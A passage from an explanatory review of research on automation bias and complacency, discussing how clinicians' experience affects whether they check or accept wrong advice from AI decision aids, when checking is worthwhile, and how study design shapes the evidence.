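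An auditing experiment by Seow in 2011, which Sutton and colleagues describe, suggests that an aid's format can narrow users' search for problems. One system made novices answer questions about a fixed set of financial controls. The other gave them a similar list but let them record strengths and weaknesses freely. Those using the fixed format were more likely to miss weaknesses that the system did not cover. The experiment did not show whether experienced auditors would do better.

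Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review focuses on the effort of checking. They searched for studies published from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation, could have done the task by hand and could have verified the output. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, including six in health care. They rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task and concluded that automation bias seems to depend on mental workload in general.

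If the review is right, experience should protect people most when it makes checking quick. A senior radiologist may need two seconds to dismiss a false mark that would take a beginner several minutes. But searching a whole mammogram for a faint cancer is hard work for everyone. This would explain why experienced radiologists resisted false alarms in the aneurysm study, while experienced British screening readers missed many more cancers when the AI had not marked them. This explanation is an inference, because the review compared tasks, not levels of experience.

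Two apparent exceptions fit the same explanation. The advanced radiology residents rejected low risk estimates, and the child-welfare staff investigated families whose risk had been underrated. Both groups already had the relevant facts in front of them, so they didn't have to search for a hidden problem.

But people can also dismiss a problem after they have found it, sometimes with good reason. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and that a reader correctly classifies 95% of women with cancer and 95% of those without it. If the reader finds something suspicious, the chance of cancer is about 10%. If an aid that is 90% accurate in both groups then finds nothing, and its errors are independent of the reader's, the chance falls to about 1.3%. A negative result from the aid should therefore reassure even a reader who is more accurate than the aid.

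That reassurance is too strong if the reader and the aid tend to be misled by the same images, or if the aid often misses subtle cancers that the reader can see. A skilled reader also needs enough tool experience to know which kinds of cancer the aid misses.

### Can it be reasonable to stop checking?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. If an aid rarely fails and the operator has other work, a sensible operator will check it only occasionally and miss some failures. A missed failure alone therefore doesn't prove that the operator monitored badly, and researchers must also show how often the operator should have looked.

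A rough rule is that a check is worthwhile if:

*chance that the aid is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check*

The next table shows how much checking it takes to catch one error if a beginner's check takes five minutes and reveals half of the aid's errors, while an expert's takes one minute and reveals 90%. These figures are also invented.

| How often the aid is wrong | Beginner's checking time per error caught | Expert's checking time per error caught |
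|---|---|---|
| 3 cases in 10 | 33 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 167 hours | 19 hours |

Job experience makes checking a tool's output easier and more effective, so experts have more reason to do it. But people who have used a reliable tool for a long time learn that it is rarely wrong, which gives them less reason to check. A senior doctor who has used the same software for years is subject to both effects.

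Parasuraman and Manzey responded by making the missing standard part of the definition. In Sutton and colleagues' summary of their account, complacency involves monitoring an automated system less often than is optimal and performing worse as a result. A missed signal alone therefore does not establish complacency. Manzey's own process-control experiments came close to this standard because the researchers decided in advance which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis.

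Those readings show what a student needed to open to be sure of a diagnosis, but not whether being sure was worth the effort, which depends on the student's other tasks and how serious a mistake would be. The reply therefore makes complacency measurable in principle, but researchers still have to define optimal monitoring, which is difficult.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for detecting complacency in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people using consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. This supports the view that they monitored poorly, rather than sensibly checking the automation less often because it was reliable. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, the opposite of what we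 would expect if growing familiarity had made them complacent.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is strongest as an argument about blame. It does little to reassure patients, because a doctor who sensibly checks one case in 50 will still miss most of the software's errors. A hospital that relies on the doctor to catch those errors has to make checking easier or give the doctor time to do it, but Lyell and colleagues warn that attempts to improve verification have had little success.

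### How study design shapes the results

The main experiments that compare people by experience differ in ways that could produce different answers even if experience always had the same effect.

| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice | Most experienced group | Unaided answers from the same people on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 50 | 5 radiologists | No |
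| Kim and colleagues, brain scans | 10 of 20 | 3 radiologists | Yes |
| Goddard, prescribing | 6 of 20 | 12 doctors | Yes |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 3 of 21 | 34 doctors | Yes |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism | 2 of 8 | 11 clinicians | No |

In most of these experiments, the aid was wrong far more often than a good aid would be in practice. This may make everyone more suspicious, but it may also exaggerate the benefit of experience. In the process-control experiments, seeing one wrong diagnosis made students much less likely to follow a later one. An expert who recognises the first bad suggestion gets this kind of warning, but a beginner who accepts it does not. If the aid were wrong only once a month, the expert would get fewer warnings and the two might behave more alike, though none of the experiments tested this.

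The studies also include too few senior participants to give strong evidence about the effect of experience. In the ear study, students abandoned correct answers after wrong advice about 11 percentage points more often than the most experienced doctors did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 320 correct first answers followed by wrong advice in each group, even if every answer were independent. The study had fewer than 80 in each group, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that experience has no effect.

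A missing baseline can instead make experience look protective when it isn't. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that experts resist incorrect advice. In one of them, a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologists may simply have been better at reading X-rays.

The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would exclude the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the aneurysm study. The cutoff was a reasonable way to avoid unreliable comparisons between people, but those two studies contain some of the clearest signs that experience protects against false-positive advice. The review's mixed findings therefore come from other studies, most of which examine whether AI helps rather than what happens when it is wrong.

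Researchers also use the word "expert" for different kinds of people. Jackson and colleagues found that some studies defined experts by years of practice and others by level of training, so a resident could count as an expert when compared with students and a novice when compared with specialists. Strong and colleagues found similar inconsistency, so they treat the idea that less experienced clinicians benefit more from AI as a hypothesis, not a finding of their review.

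Broad experience categories can also hide a change in direction. If the risk of following wrong advice falls during training and rises again after years of using a reliable aid, a comparison of people with more and less than ten years of practice might show no difference.

Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find such changes. Only one of the 45 studies in the scoping review examined how clinicians' use of AI changed over time, and only two took place in real clinical settings. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so the review can't show what happens after experienced clinicians learn when they were wrong to trust the AI.
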